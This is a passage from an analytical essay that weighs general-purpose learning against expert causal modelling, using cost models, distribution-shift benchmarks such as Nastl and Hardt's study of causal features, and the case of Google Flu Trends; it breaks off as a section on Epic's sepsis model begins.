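general system: 1,000,000 + 1,000N

causal analysis: 20,000N.

The general system is cheaper for 53 or more tasks, the point at which 19,000N exceeds 1,000,000. With 52 tasks it costs $1,052,000, compared with $1,040,000 for the causal analyses. With 1,000 tasks it costs $2 million, compared with $20 million.

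This comparison assumes that both methods answer the customer's question, which is true for decisions like carrying an umbrella but not for decisions like paying for a rain dance. If a company already has the general system, a causal analysis of one more task costs an extra $19,000. It is worth buying if it avoids an expected loss of more than $19,000 on that task. Let L be the cost of a wrong decision and p the probability that the analysis corrects one. Experts also make mistakes, so let q be the probability that the analysis turns a right decision into a wrong one. The condition is then

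(p − q)L > 19,000.

Suppose a firm would lose $500,000 by running a useless discount campaign or by rejecting a good one. If an expert's analysis corrects a wrong decision in 10% of cases and reverses a right one in 2%, it saves an expected $40,000 and is worth buying. If it reverses a right decision in 7% of cases, it saves only $15,000 and isn't worth buying. With only $50,000 at stake, an expert who never reversed a right decision would have to correct a wrong one in more than 38% of cases for the analysis to be worth buying.

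A company can also mix the two methods. If 50 of its 1,000 tasks meet the condition, it can pay for experts on those and use the general system for the other 950. This costs $2.95 million, compared with $20 million for analyzing every task causally.

The result depends heavily on the costs per task, as three variations show.

| Assumption | Extra cost of a causal analysis, per task | General system is cheaper from task number |
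|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $19,000 | 53 |
| The general system needs new labels and checks, so each task costs $15,000 | $5,000 | 201 |
| Ten customers share one causal graph, so each analysis costs $6,500 | $5,500 | 182 |
| Software drafts the graph, so each analysis costs $3,000 | $2,000 | 501 |

The extra $19,000 appears on an invoice, but the company usually has to guess p and q. It can't get them from a held-out score, and if it acts on the expert's advice, it may never learn how the other decision would have turned out. Some companies will therefore turn down analyses that would have paid for themselves, and others will buy analyses that don't.

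### Getting a causal graph from an expert

In *DoWhy*, Sharma, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2021) describe obtaining plausible assumptions for the causal graph as potentially the biggest challenge in the whole analysis. They work at Microsoft Research and develop DoWhy, a free software library for causal inference that people had downloaded more than 300,000 times by then. The user supplies the graph, which takes expert input. Much of the process after that is automatic. The software works out whether the data can identify the effect and which variables to adjust for, estimates the effect and runs some checks.

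Sharma and colleagues often found it difficult to get the knowledge needed for a causal graph from experts. Experts struggled to decide which factors belonged in the graph, to separate outside influences from variables that the system itself determines, and to describe the relationships at the right level of detail. Some confused correlation with causation. Perhaps the most serious problem was that even experts sometimes didn't understand the system well enough, and paying for more of their time wouldn't solve that. This account is based on the researchers' work with users and gives no counts or timings, so it doesn't quantify the cost of these difficulties.

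Judging all 190 pairs among 20 variables would take an expert about 16 hours, assuming five minutes per pair. To estimate the effect of a single treatment, the expert could instead classify the 18 variables other than the treatment and outcome, for example as common causes or as steps between the two. This would take an hour and a half at the same speed. Sharma and colleagues suggest such partial graphs as one remedy. They also suggest that software could present experts with what-if scenarios, or accept looser statements, such as that one variable never lowers another.

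A single wrong judgment can still ruin the result. In one simulation, the treatment affects the outcome only through an intermediate variable, M. Treatment raises the probability that M = 1 from 5% to 95%, and the outcome is 10M plus noise, so the true effect is 10 × 0.9 = 9. An analyst who mistakes M for a common cause adjusts for it and gets an estimate of about zero, with a narrow confidence interval that makes it look trustworthy.

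DoWhy's checks can catch some errors. One replaces the treatment with random numbers, and another replaces the outcome. In both cases the estimated effect should fall to about zero, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with the analysis. But the mistaken analysis of M would pass both checks, because the random numbers have no relation to the other variables. Sharma and colleagues stress that such tests can rule out some bad models but can't confirm a good one. A customer who wants more assurance has to pay for a second expert or an experiment.

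### Human work in general-purpose systems

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week. In *A Better Lesson*, he argues that successful learning systems also contain a great deal of human work, which Sutton leaves out of the comparison. Convolutional networks, the usual choice for labeling images, recognize an object wherever it appears in a picture because people designed them to. People also choose the network's architecture, plan its training and label the data. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to move human work elsewhere and then stop counting it.

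Brooks thinks some of this work still needs doing. In a well-known demonstration, a few pieces of tape on a stop sign led a network trained for driving to classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, he says, because they know stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. The network had no built-in way to work out an object's real color from the light reaching the camera. A larger training set might fix that, but someone would have to assemble and label it.

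Brooks shows that people still do some of the work, but the economic argument depends on how often they have to repeat it. Convolution works on photographs, X-rays and satellite images, so applying it to a new task adds nothing to the cost of developing it. Sutton's essay lists it among the few things modern vision systems build in. A new task often needs new labels, however. In the cost model, a better architecture raises the one-time cost of $1,000,000, while new labels raise the $1,000 cost of each task.

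Large language models make the distinction harder to draw because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, argues that games, where information is free, are a poor analogy for language. A program can generate extra examples of what a summary looks like, but the facts in the summary have to come from people. In the accompanying ICLR blog post, Rogers suggests that language models may even be evidence against the bitter lesson, because their success depends on the scale of human data and not just computation.

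Developers also pay experts directly. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the blogger Dwarkesh Patel quotes Beren Millidge, who describes billions of dollars going to PhDs, doctors and other specialists for questions, sample answers and examples of reasoning. Millidge compares this to a large-scale "reprise of the expert systems era", except that the experts now provide examples instead of rules. The bottleneck has partly returned, but one set of training examples can improve a model that customers use for many kinds of work, whereas DEC's rules served one company's products. Even if the general system in the cost model cost $1 billion to build, it would be cheaper from the 52,632nd task onward.

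Computation also costs money. Brooks pointed out in 2019 that only very large companies could afford to train many of the leading networks, and that progress in chips was slowing. Some chip designers expected the computing power of a single chip to double every 20 years instead of every year. If the price of computation halved only that often, the $1 million calculation would still cost $500,000 after 20 years, and Sutton's mechanism would be much weaker.

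Higher spending can make up for slower progress in chips, at least for a while. The economist Joy Buchanan, writing for Econlib in 2026, accepts that scaling has worked but attributes the pace of progress partly to an unprecedented amount of investment. Sutton's explanation rests on the falling price of computation, so it does not cover gains that came from spending more. Using human knowledge can also reduce the amount of computation needed. Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, argues that imitating people saves an extraordinary amount of it compared with relearning everything from scratch.

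### Where the effects of actions come from

None of Sutton's four cases required anyone to estimate the effect of an intervention from existing records. In speech and vision, the task is to identify the right word or label, and prediction is enough, as in the umbrella example. Chess and Go programs do choose actions, but people had given them a complete causal model of each game in a short set of rules.

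AlphaZero mastered chess and Go without human examples, but it was given the rules. Its successor, MuZero, learned the consequences of moves by playing, though it still needed software that ran the game. A hospital has no such software for its patients, and anyone who writes a program to simulate them has to build in assumptions about what each treatment does.

Sutton's more recent statements about what an agent should know come close to the views of causal modelers. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that an agent's knowledge is about what will happen if it takes some action, and about which events follow others. He criticized language models for learning what a person would say instead of what would happen in the world. Hu (2026), in *Turing Award Winner Richard Sutton*, reports on a talk in Shanghai in which Sutton said a model of the world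 should answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?", which is a question about an intervention.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about where causal knowledge should come from. Sutton wants agents to get it by acting and observing the results, without an expert. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Sutton had left his previous company to build AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts of power. His co-founder, Khurram Javed, argues in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that artificially generated training data don't remove the need for experts, because someone has to decide which data are worth generating. To train a drone to navigate by echoes like a bat, for example, a company would first have to hire people who understood echolocation.

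The interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies had trained their systems mostly in simulation, with good results. Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulator and to correct it whenever they found that it differed from real roads. Such a simulator works as a causal model because it predicts what happens when the car brakes or turns. The engineers' salaries are the cost of its domain input.

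Learning by acting works better for a phone assistant, which can try thousands of small changes a day, than for choosing a job or setting a minimum wage. For decisions like the last two, someone still has to supply assumptions or find a suitable natural experiment, and Sutton's cases don't show that more computation would replace either.

### What selected cases can show

Sutton chose his four cases because they illustrate the lesson, so we can't tell from them how often it holds. Suppose general methods had won half of 100 contests against expert knowledge. If four contests were chosen at random, general methods would have won all four only about 6% of the time, but an author looking for examples could easily pick four from the 50 wins. A fair count would have to include general methods that failed and expert systems that succeeded.

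Sutton also says that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term and loses in the long run, but he doesn't say how long that takes. In 1986, XCON was a clear success for expert knowledge, yet a believer in the lesson could have said that the long run hadn't arrived. DEC had to configure its orders that year, so a better method 20 years later would have been no use to it. A company choosing a method needs to know how long its investment will pay off, and it can't learn that from the four cases.

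Comparing AlphaGo with AlphaZero gives stronger evidence, because AlphaGo learned partly from human games and AlphaZero, which didn't, was the better player. Buchanan calls game-playing AI "a clean natural experiment", but removing the human games may not explain the whole improvement. Sutton himself told Patel that AlphaZero also used a learning technique that AlphaGo lacked.

Sutton is now less certain than some of his lesson's followers that it will continue to hold. He told Patel that it was an observation about 70 years of history and need not apply to the next 70. In the Sequoia Capital podcast, he calls language models both a positive and a negative example, because they scaled enormously with computation but depend on human writing, which he expects to hold them back eventually. He also says there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge in principle and that it should work together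 with learning.

The cases show that experts can be wrong about which tasks need their knowledge. Many chess, Go and speech researchers were confident that their tasks needed it, but programs with much less of it later did better. That is a reason to test a causal modeler's claim that a predictor needs causal knowledge instead of accepting it on authority. The test can be more direct than comparing rival programs, because a researcher can train the same algorithm on the same data twice, once with all the features and once with only the causes.

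## Benchmarks: causal features against all features

Nastl and Hardt ran this test on 16 prediction tasks in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024). Earlier benchmarks were less direct because most used photographs, and nobody can sort individual pixels into causes and effects of a label. Researchers instead compared whole algorithms, some of which try to find stable features themselves.

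### Colored digits

The best known of these algorithms is *invariant risk minimization* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019. Ordinary training pools data from all training environments and minimizes the average error. IRM instead learns a summary of the inputs from which the same classifier predicts as well as possible in every environment. It automates the search for an invariant set of variables without an expert, using only data from several labeled environments.

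The usual demonstration uses handwritten digits in two colors. Color agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in another, but disagrees 90% of the time in the test environment. If the digit's shape gives the right label 75% of the time in every environment, color is the better clue during training, so ordinary training relies on it. But a classifier that uses only color should be 90% confident in one training environment and 80% in the other, so no single color classifier is best in both. A classifier that uses only shape should be 75% confident in both, so the same one is best in both, which is the property IRM looks for. In the test environment, the color classifier's accuracy falls from an average of 85% to 10%, while the shape classifier's stays at 75%.

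Arjovsky and colleagues found that IRM relied mainly on shape and did much better than ordinary training on the reversed digits, but the size of its advantage depends on the setup. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained several methods on a milder version of the task. With 500 training digits, IRM classified 72% of digits correctly in the new environment, and ordinary training 69%. With 2,000 digits, the scores were 91% and 90%. A classifier given the digits in gray scored 82% and 93%, so removing the color, which takes one piece of domain input, worked better than either method.

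### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) tested whether such methods also help with more realistic images. They built DomainBed, a suite of seven datasets, each with several environments, and ran nine algorithms on it. Carefully implemented ordinary training performed as well as the best published methods on all seven datasets. No specialized method, including IRM, consistently beat it.

They also argued that an algorithm for new environments is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. A user can't choose them by accuracy in the new environment, because its labels aren't available. On the colored digits, choosing them by accuracy on held-out cases from the training environments would favor color, which is 85% accurate, over shape, which is 75% accurate. An invariant method can therefore fail because of how people tune it, even if some setting would have worked.

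DomainBed's datasets may also have given the specialized methods little opportunity to show an advantage. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a rival benchmark, points out that only the colored digits deliberately include a correlation between environment and label that later reverses. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), researchers added such correlations to medical data, and the specialized methods clearly beat ordinary training only when the misleading correlation was extreme. In that case, ordinary training did worse than chance once the correlation reversed, but the specialized methods were still much less accurate than a model trained without the added correlation.

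### Sorting features by their causal role

Spreadsheet-like data allow a more direct test, because the columns have names like "age" and "education" and people can judge what causes what. In 2023, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt published TableShift, a benchmark of prediction tasks on such data with natural differences between environments, or domains. They also found that no specialized method consistently beat ordinary training.

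Nastl and Hardt took 14 tasks from TableShift and two from earlier research. The tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and each asks for a classification, such as whether somebody has diabetes or is unemployed. They sorted the features of each task as follows:

- A feature is *causal* if it almost certainly affects the target and the reverse is hard to argue.
- The *arguably causal* set contains all the causal features and adds those that affect the target but might also be affected by it, and those that plausibly affect it.
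- A feature is *anti-causal* if the target almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue.
- The last set contains all the features.

In the diabetes task, the domains are racial groups and there are 25 features. Nastl and Hardt counted four as causal: education, sex, marital status and having smoked. Obesity, diet, exercise, alcohol and mental health are only arguably causal, because a diagnosis can change them too. For example, people with diabetes have a reason to eat better, and insulin treatment can make them gain weight. The six anti-causal features are high blood pressure, high cholesterol, coronary heart disease, heart attacks, strokes and health insurance, which people with diabetes have more reason to buy.

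This sorting took a lot of domain input. Nastl and Hardt consulted published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner. Excluding two intensive-care tasks, they had 691 features to classify, which would take about 58 hours at five minutes each. They were confident that 122 of these were causal and considered another 328 arguably causal, so nearly half remained in doubt. The two intensive-care tasks have 7,491 features each, of which they classified five as causal and another 1,440 as arguably causal. A company that wanted a causal predictor would have to pay for similar work on each new target, and might end up with a similar number of doubtful cases.

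### Training and results

Nastl and Hardt then trained many kinds of model on each set of features. These included several neural networks and boosted decision trees such as XGBoost, which add up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They also tested methods designed for robustness and five causal methods, including IRM. The causal methods need at least two training domains with enough data, so they could be run on only eight tasks. For each method, they tried 50 settings and chose the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. The main results required training about 42,000 models.

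On all 16 tasks, models using every feature had the highest accuracy, or were within the margin of error of it, both in the training domains and in the new one. Models using the arguably causal features also beat those using only the causal features, or were within the margin of error of them, in both settings on every task. On seven tasks, models limited to causal features did little more than predict the most common label for everyone.

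Causal features rarely offset their lower accuracy with a clearly smaller drop in accuracy in a new domain. The drop was significantly larger for causal features than for all features on seven tasks, and clearly smaller on only one, hospital mortality. On that task, the models using causal features predicted the most common outcome for every patient. A model that ignores its inputs can have almost no drop, so the size of the drop is a poor measure of quality.

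Five tasks had anti-causal features, which theory suggests are the riskiest. Used alone, these features predicted no better than a constant guess in the training domains, and on two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy in the new domain on all five tasks. A feature that is useless alone can still help in combination with others. Suppose that 15% of people have diabetes, and 35% of people with heart disease do. A classifier that uses only heart disease should still answer "no" for everybody. But if a person's other features imply a 40% risk, and heart disease is independent evidence, it raises the risk to 67% and changes the answer to "yes".

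None of the five causal methods improved on a standard learner trained on the arguably causal features. Causal discovery algorithms rarely identified any causes. The PC algorithm, which infers a graph from conditional independences, found causes on four of 14 tasks. On one of them, it classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when it is more plausibly a result.

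Nastl and Hardt also checked whether errors in how they sorted the features could explain the result. They removed causal features one at a time, added features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets for each task. The only exception was ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. Some subsets beat the full set there, and every subset that did so left out the skill being tested, such as rounding. Nastl and Hardt could not explain this exception, but it doesn't favor causal predictors, because the skill surely affects whether the student gets the answer right.

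They offer a simple reason why using all features might work. If two domains differ only in how common each type of person is, and not in what happens to people of a given type, the best classifier for one domain is also the best for the other. More features describe each person's type more fully, and a modern learner with enough data can come close to the best classifier. They add that social scientists don't expect causal effects to be the same everywhere. Smaller classes, for example, helped pupils much more in Tennessee than in California.

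### Where the additional accuracy came from

In *When Shift Happens* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues used the same sorting on a smaller group of TableShift tasks. They averaged over random settings instead of tuning each method, which helps show how much each step from one set of features to the next contributed.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
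|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

*Average accuracy in new domains. Group DRO minimizes the error in the worst training group, and VREx penalizes differences in error between environments.*

For XGBoost, moving from the causal to the arguably causal features added 6.8 points, and including the remaining features added only another 0.3. Three of the other four methods did slightly worse with all features than with the arguably causal ones. Nastl and Hardt's tuned models showed no such advantage for the arguably causal features, but in 15 of their 16 tasks the accuracy drop was indistinguishable between the two sets. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from excluding features that are only arguably causal, and much less of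 it from excluding features that nobody would call causes.

Reddy and colleagues attribute the pattern to hidden common causes, for which additional features can serve as proxies. To test this, they split the information that a model's output carries about the target into several terms. *Conditional informativeness* is the information the features provide about the target within a single environment. *Concept shift* is the information the environment adds about the target once the features are known, so it is zero when the relation between features and target is the same in every environment. Their *sign consistency* score is the share of comparisons in which a term moved in the helpful direction when a larger set of features improved accuracy.

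For concept shift, all five methods scored between 0.89 and 0.94, so when extra features helped, they almost always appeared to make the relation with the target more stable. For conditional informativeness, XGBoost scored 0.89, IRM 0.78 and the ordinary neural network 0.75. These differences are small, since all the scores are consistent with 36 comparisons per method, which would make these three 32, 28 and 27 out of 36.

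Reddy and colleagues' accuracy scores are more trustworthy than their explanation. Concept shift can't exceed one bit for a yes-or-no target, because that is all the information the target contains. Yet the published estimates are between 1.88 and 2.13 for seven of the eight datasets, so the estimation method must be inflating at least this term. Reddy and colleagues also treat several kinds of shift occurring together as a sign of hidden common causes, but a change in the mechanism itself can produce the same shifts. They mention that American states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, which would change who gets them even if the data included every relevant cause.

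### The features called causal were often unstable

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied to Nastl and Hardt by looking at individual features. They examined income, public health insurance and voting, three of the tasks with the largest gaps between causal and all-features predictors. Using charts from the original study, they compared how much each feature's relation with the target changed between domains.

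Many of the features whose relations with the target changed most were ones that Nastl and Hardt had labeled causal or arguably causal. In the income task, these included place of birth and race. In the insurance task, they included age, difficulty with memory or concentration, and difficulty seeing, along with personal income from the arguably causal set. For many of the other features, the relation hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the labels were wrong or that unrecorded variables confounded the relations. They also conclude that a predictor using all features performed better because it could use the stable ones.

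They also built a simulation in which the causal predictor can have the lower error. The target is y = ax + s(b·r) + noise, where x is the causal feature, r is a list of features they call non-causal, and s is 1 in training. The all-features predictor has the lower error when s stays at 1, and the causal predictor does when s becomes −1. They show the result as a chart, but the errors are easy to work out for a simple case. If a and b are 1, r is a single feature, and x, r and the noise are independent with variance 1, then the causal predictor's mean squared error is 1 + s² and the all-features predictor's is 1 + (1 − s)².

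| Value of s in the new domain | Causal feature only | All features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 (the relation disappears) | 1 | 2 |
| −1 (the relation reverses) | 2 | 5 |

The ranking changes once the relation has lost half its strength, well before it reverses. But the simulation is an odd illustration of a non-causal feature, because r enters the equation for y directly. If the equation is read as a causal model, r is a second cause of y whose effect changes.

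Nastl and Hardt say that their results don't contradict the theory and that its assumptions probably fail in data like these. Machlanski and colleagues agree that the assumptions fail here, but they object to calling this a test of causal generalization. The distinction matters little to a company, which would also have to rely on experts to sort features by their probable role and, unlike Machlanski and colleagues, would have no labels from the new domain to check their sorting against. The evidence from these three tasks suggests that, when data from several past domains exist, checking stability across them is more useful than trusting the label "causal".

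They add that a recorded cause can predict poorly because it was measured badly, while an effect of the target may have been measured well. An expert could therefore be right about every causal direction and still choose the worse set of features.

### Whether the benchmarks contain harmful shifts

A benchmark can reveal the danger of a misleading correlation only if the correlation no longer holds in the test data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular benchmarks fail this requirement. They start from a pattern called *accuracy on the line*: models that are more accurate in the training domain tend to be more accurate in the new domain too, so plotting one accuracy against the other puts the models roughly along a rising line.

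On the colored digits, the line would fall because models with higher training accuracy would have lower test accuracy. A model that uses only color scores 85% in training and 10% in the test, one that uses only shape scores 75% in both, and models that rely partly on color fall in between. Salaudeen and colleagues derive the exact conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on a misleading feature, and show that accuracy on the line disappears under these conditions. They audited leading datasets and found a rising line in most of them. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the audit covered image datasets from two suites, DomainBed and WILDS, but that the team found harmful correlations in Civil Comments, a collection of two million comments from news sites.

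In one set of chest X-rays used to train a detector for collapsed lungs, many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment. A model could therefore score well by detecting the tube but miss patients who hadn't been treated yet. A test set from another hospital would not reveal this problem if its patients had tubes too.

Averages can also hide such failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of similar cases on which models with higher accuracy in training had lower accuracy in the new domain. Some of these groups contained more than half of the test set. Suppose a better model gains 10 points on 45% of the cases and loses 5 points on the other 55%. Its overall accuracy still rises by 1.75 points. A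 search for such groups will tend to find some by luck, but the cases in these groups had something recognizable in common, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

This criticism weakens DomainBed as evidence against causal methods. It weakens Nastl and Hardt's study less, because they chose tasks with natural shifts and asked what works on them. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend benchmarks where in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy don't rise together, such as those built on natural interventions like a pandemic. Such benchmarks would show which methods still work after a harmful shift, but not how often users will face one, because researchers would have selected the benchmarks for containing such a shift.

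### When algorithms can find the stable features

Even when the test data contain a harmful shift, a method like IRM has to use its training environments to recognize the unstable features. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports a small experiment that varied an added training environment. When color agreed with the label 70% of the time in that environment, the algorithms were far less accurate on the reversed digits than elsewhere. When color instead disagreed with the label 80% of the time, the worst accuracy was much closer to the typical one.

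Zhou and colleagues turned this into a theory. They measure diversity by γ, which is larger when the training environments differ more in how the misleading features behave. In their simplest model, if there is no such difference, no amount of data can separate stable features from misleading ones. Otherwise, the number of cases needed per environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (Eγ²),

where d is the number of features, k the number of stable ones and E the number of environments. Doubling the number of environments halves the required data, whereas doubling their diversity divides it by four.

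In simulations with 20 features, four of them stable, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of stable features found from 20% to 100%. Picking four features at random would find 20% on average. Using ten times as many cases raised the share found from 70% to 100%.

Computation can also be an obstacle. Zhou and colleagues construct problems where trying every combination of features finds the stable ones from a moderate amount of data, but no fast algorithm can, provided that a related pattern-finding problem is as hard as they assume. In one simulation, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many cases as exhaustive search. But exhaustive search is practical only on a small scale, because the number of sets to check rises from 4,845 when choosing four features out of 20 to about 17 trillion when choosing ten out of 100.

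They also tested IRM on the colored digits and two sets of photographs, CelebA and Waterbirds. In CelebA, the task is to detect blond hair, and the misleading clue is the person's sex. In Waterbirds, the task is to recognize the type of bird, and the misleading clue is the background.

| Dataset and training environments | Ordinary training | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits, no diversity | 54% | 61% | – |
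| Colored digits, high diversity | 76% | 84% | – |
| CelebA, strong misleading clue | 76% | 82% | 85% |
| CelebA, clue removed | 89% | 90% | 91% |
| Waterbirds, strong misleading clue | 68% | 74% | 79% |
| Waterbirds, clue removed | 84% | 86% | 87% |

*Accuracy in the worst group, such as water birds photographed on land.*

The specialized methods beat ordinary training in every row, by up to 11 points, so they can protect the people or cases for which a correlation fails. But these results don't fully match the theory. On the digits, IRM beat ordinary training by 7 points even with no diversity, when it had no differences between environments to learn from. On the photographs, its lead shrank from 6 points to 1 or 2 at higher diversity. Zhou and colleagues count removing the misleading clue there as higher diversity, and removing it makes the task easier for every method.

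### Causal structure as a preference

A causal graph can also guide a learner without excluding any features. *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses one for feature engineering, which means creating new inputs by transforming and combining existing columns. The system, which involves no expert, first runs NOTEARS to estimate the graph and sorts the columns into direct causes of the target, indirect causes and others. Three cooperating agents then learn by trial and reward which groups to combine and how, with a bonus for using likely causes.

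On 14 of 15 public datasets, CAFE had the best score of the feature-engineering methods compared. Malarkkan and colleagues also tested it under two kinds of shift. In the controlled tests, they perturbed the inputs but kept the mechanism that produces the target, and CAFE's performance fell a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest competing methods. Those shifts satisfy the invariance assumption by design, so a causal method should do well on them.

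The other three tests used American census data, where invariance isn't guaranteed. Malarkkan and colleagues trained on California data and tested on Texas in one test and Ohio in another. In the third, they trained on data from 2014 and tested on data from 2018. CAFE kept between 91.4% and 95.2% of its original performance, so a score of 0.80 would fall to between 0.73 and 0.76. In two of the three tests, GRFG, a similar system without causal guidance, did worse than a model that used the raw columns.

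This is the most favorable result for causal structure among these benchmarks, but Malarkkan and colleagues tested a different question from Nastl and Hardt's. They compared CAFE with other ways of creating features, and CAFE could use any column. It is also unclear how causal CAFE's graph is. Reisach and colleagues found that NOTEARS tends to order variables by their variance, and Malarkkan and colleagues did not first rescale the original columns to a common variance. Changing a column's unit could therefore change whether CAFE treats that column as a cause. The graph might still help by grouping related columns, and replacing it with groups based on correlation reduced performance by 8% on a wine dataset and 3% on a house-price dataset.

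### From typical shifts to severe ones

Using all the features is the best default for someone who wants accurate predictions in another state, hospital or year. Causal predictors won on none of the 16 tasks, which is strong evidence, though weaker than it looks. Even if the tasks were an independent random sample, a causal predictor that wins on 17% of similar tasks would have a 5% chance of winning none of the 16. The tasks also aren't independent, since four come from one census survey, two from a health survey and two from a set of hospital records.

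The benchmarks provide less evidence about rare but severe shifts. Nastl and Hardt's simulations are consistent with the theory that causal features become the best choice only after a strong shift. Suppose that, compared with using only causal features, using all features gains g points of accuracy in ordinary conditions and loses l points after a severe shift. Using only causal features is then more accurate on average if severe shifts occur in more than g/(g + l) of cases.

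With XGBoost's average scores, g is about 7.1 points when all features are compared with the strictly causal ones. If a severe shift would mean a loss of 40 points, more than 15% of shifts would have to be severe to justify using only the strictly causal features. For the arguably causal features, g is only about 0.3 points and the threshold falls to 0.7%. A careful hospital might well give up 0.3 points if the restriction worked. But the restriction might not work, because the arguably causal set can include partial effects of the target, such as a patient's weight after starting insulin.

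None of these benchmarks tests an intervention, and a model restricted to causes would still not reliably predict the effect of one. Nastl and Hardt list education as a cause, but they warn that unrecorded variables may confound such relations. Even a perfectly accurate prediction from education would therefore not show how many cases another year of school would prevent.

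## Field evidence: deployed predictors and causal estimates checked by experiments

Unlike benchmarks, deployment exposes predictors to shifts that researchers did not choose. Google Flu Trends, a prominent early big-data project, failed twice within four years, once by underestimating flu and once by overestimating it.

### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate how much flu there was in the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, but with a delay of one to three weeks. Google's estimates came out about a day after each week ended.

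Google Flu Trends needed almost no domain input. Software compared weekly counts of the 50 million most common searches from 2003 to 2007 with the CDC's figures and kept the 45 that matched best, according to *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013). A linear formula then turned the combined volume of those searches into an estimated share of doctor visits. The developers held back one flu season as a test. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, reports that the estimates matched that season about as well as the training seasons.

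A new flu strain, H1N1, reached the United States in spring 2009. At the peak of the first wave, 2.7% of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, while Google's estimate was 1.5%. Olson and colleagues calculate that, over the whole wave, Google's system picked up only 3% of the illness above the normal seasonal level.

The main reason seems to be that people changed what they searched for. Searches about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, or their symptoms, made up 48% of the model's search volume, and searches about flu symptoms only 8%. Cook and colleagues found that during the pandemic people searched for complications less than the amount of flu would have suggested, while the search "symptoms of flu" continued to track the CDC's data. Searches are anti-causal features because illness prompts people to make them, and a new strain in an unusual season changed which searches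 people made when illness prompted them.

Google retrained the model in September 2009, using data from the first months of the pandemic. The new version used about 160 searches, mostly about flu symptoms. Its estimates for the first wave had a correlation of 0.95 with the CDC's figures, but that wave was now part of its training data. In the winter of 2012/13 it overestimated flu instead, putting the peak at 10.6% of doctor visits when the true peak was 6.1%. Checking only the correlation would have missed this error, because the weekly estimates still explained 90% of the variation in the CDC's figures that season.

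*Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) lists three flaws in the original design of Google Flu Trends. Google didn't update the model as new CDC reports arrived, it combined all the searches into one number so that their weights couldn't change separately, and it ignored the recent course of the epidemic. The paper's model, ARGO, is refitted every week on the previous two years of data. It weights each search separately, drops the ones that add nothing, and includes past flu levels.

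| Method | March 2009 to July 2015 | 2012/13 season |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat last week's CDC figure | 1 | 1 |
| Google Flu Trends | 2.22 | 4.45 |
| Last three weeks of CDC data, refitted weekly | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| The same plus Google Flu Trends | 0.91 | 1.28 |
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.69 |

*Root mean squared error, relative to repeating last week's figure.*

Over the whole period, Google's estimates were less accurate than repeating the previous week's figure. But *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* reports that adding Google's estimates to a constantly updated model reduced its average error by 16.0% to 52.7%, compared with using past flu levels alone.

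Google closed Flu Trends in 2015. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, later corrected its published estimates with a general-purpose learner that used the previous three weeks of estimates and CDC data. This reduced the mean squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012/13. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's first figures, which the CDC later revised as late reports arrived from doctors.

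Retraining was therefore enough when done weekly rather than yearly, because the correct flu figures kept arriving. ARGO also underestimated flu when H1N1 first appeared, but it corrected itself a week later. A causal model might have helped in those first days if an epidemiologist had warned that searches for bronchitis depend on the strain. But avoiding the 2012/13 error would have required someone to foresee an unprecedented surge in searches.

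### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals also eventually learn whether a prediction was right, but retraining is a less complete remedy for them. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built a model to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model computes a risk score from a patient's record, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

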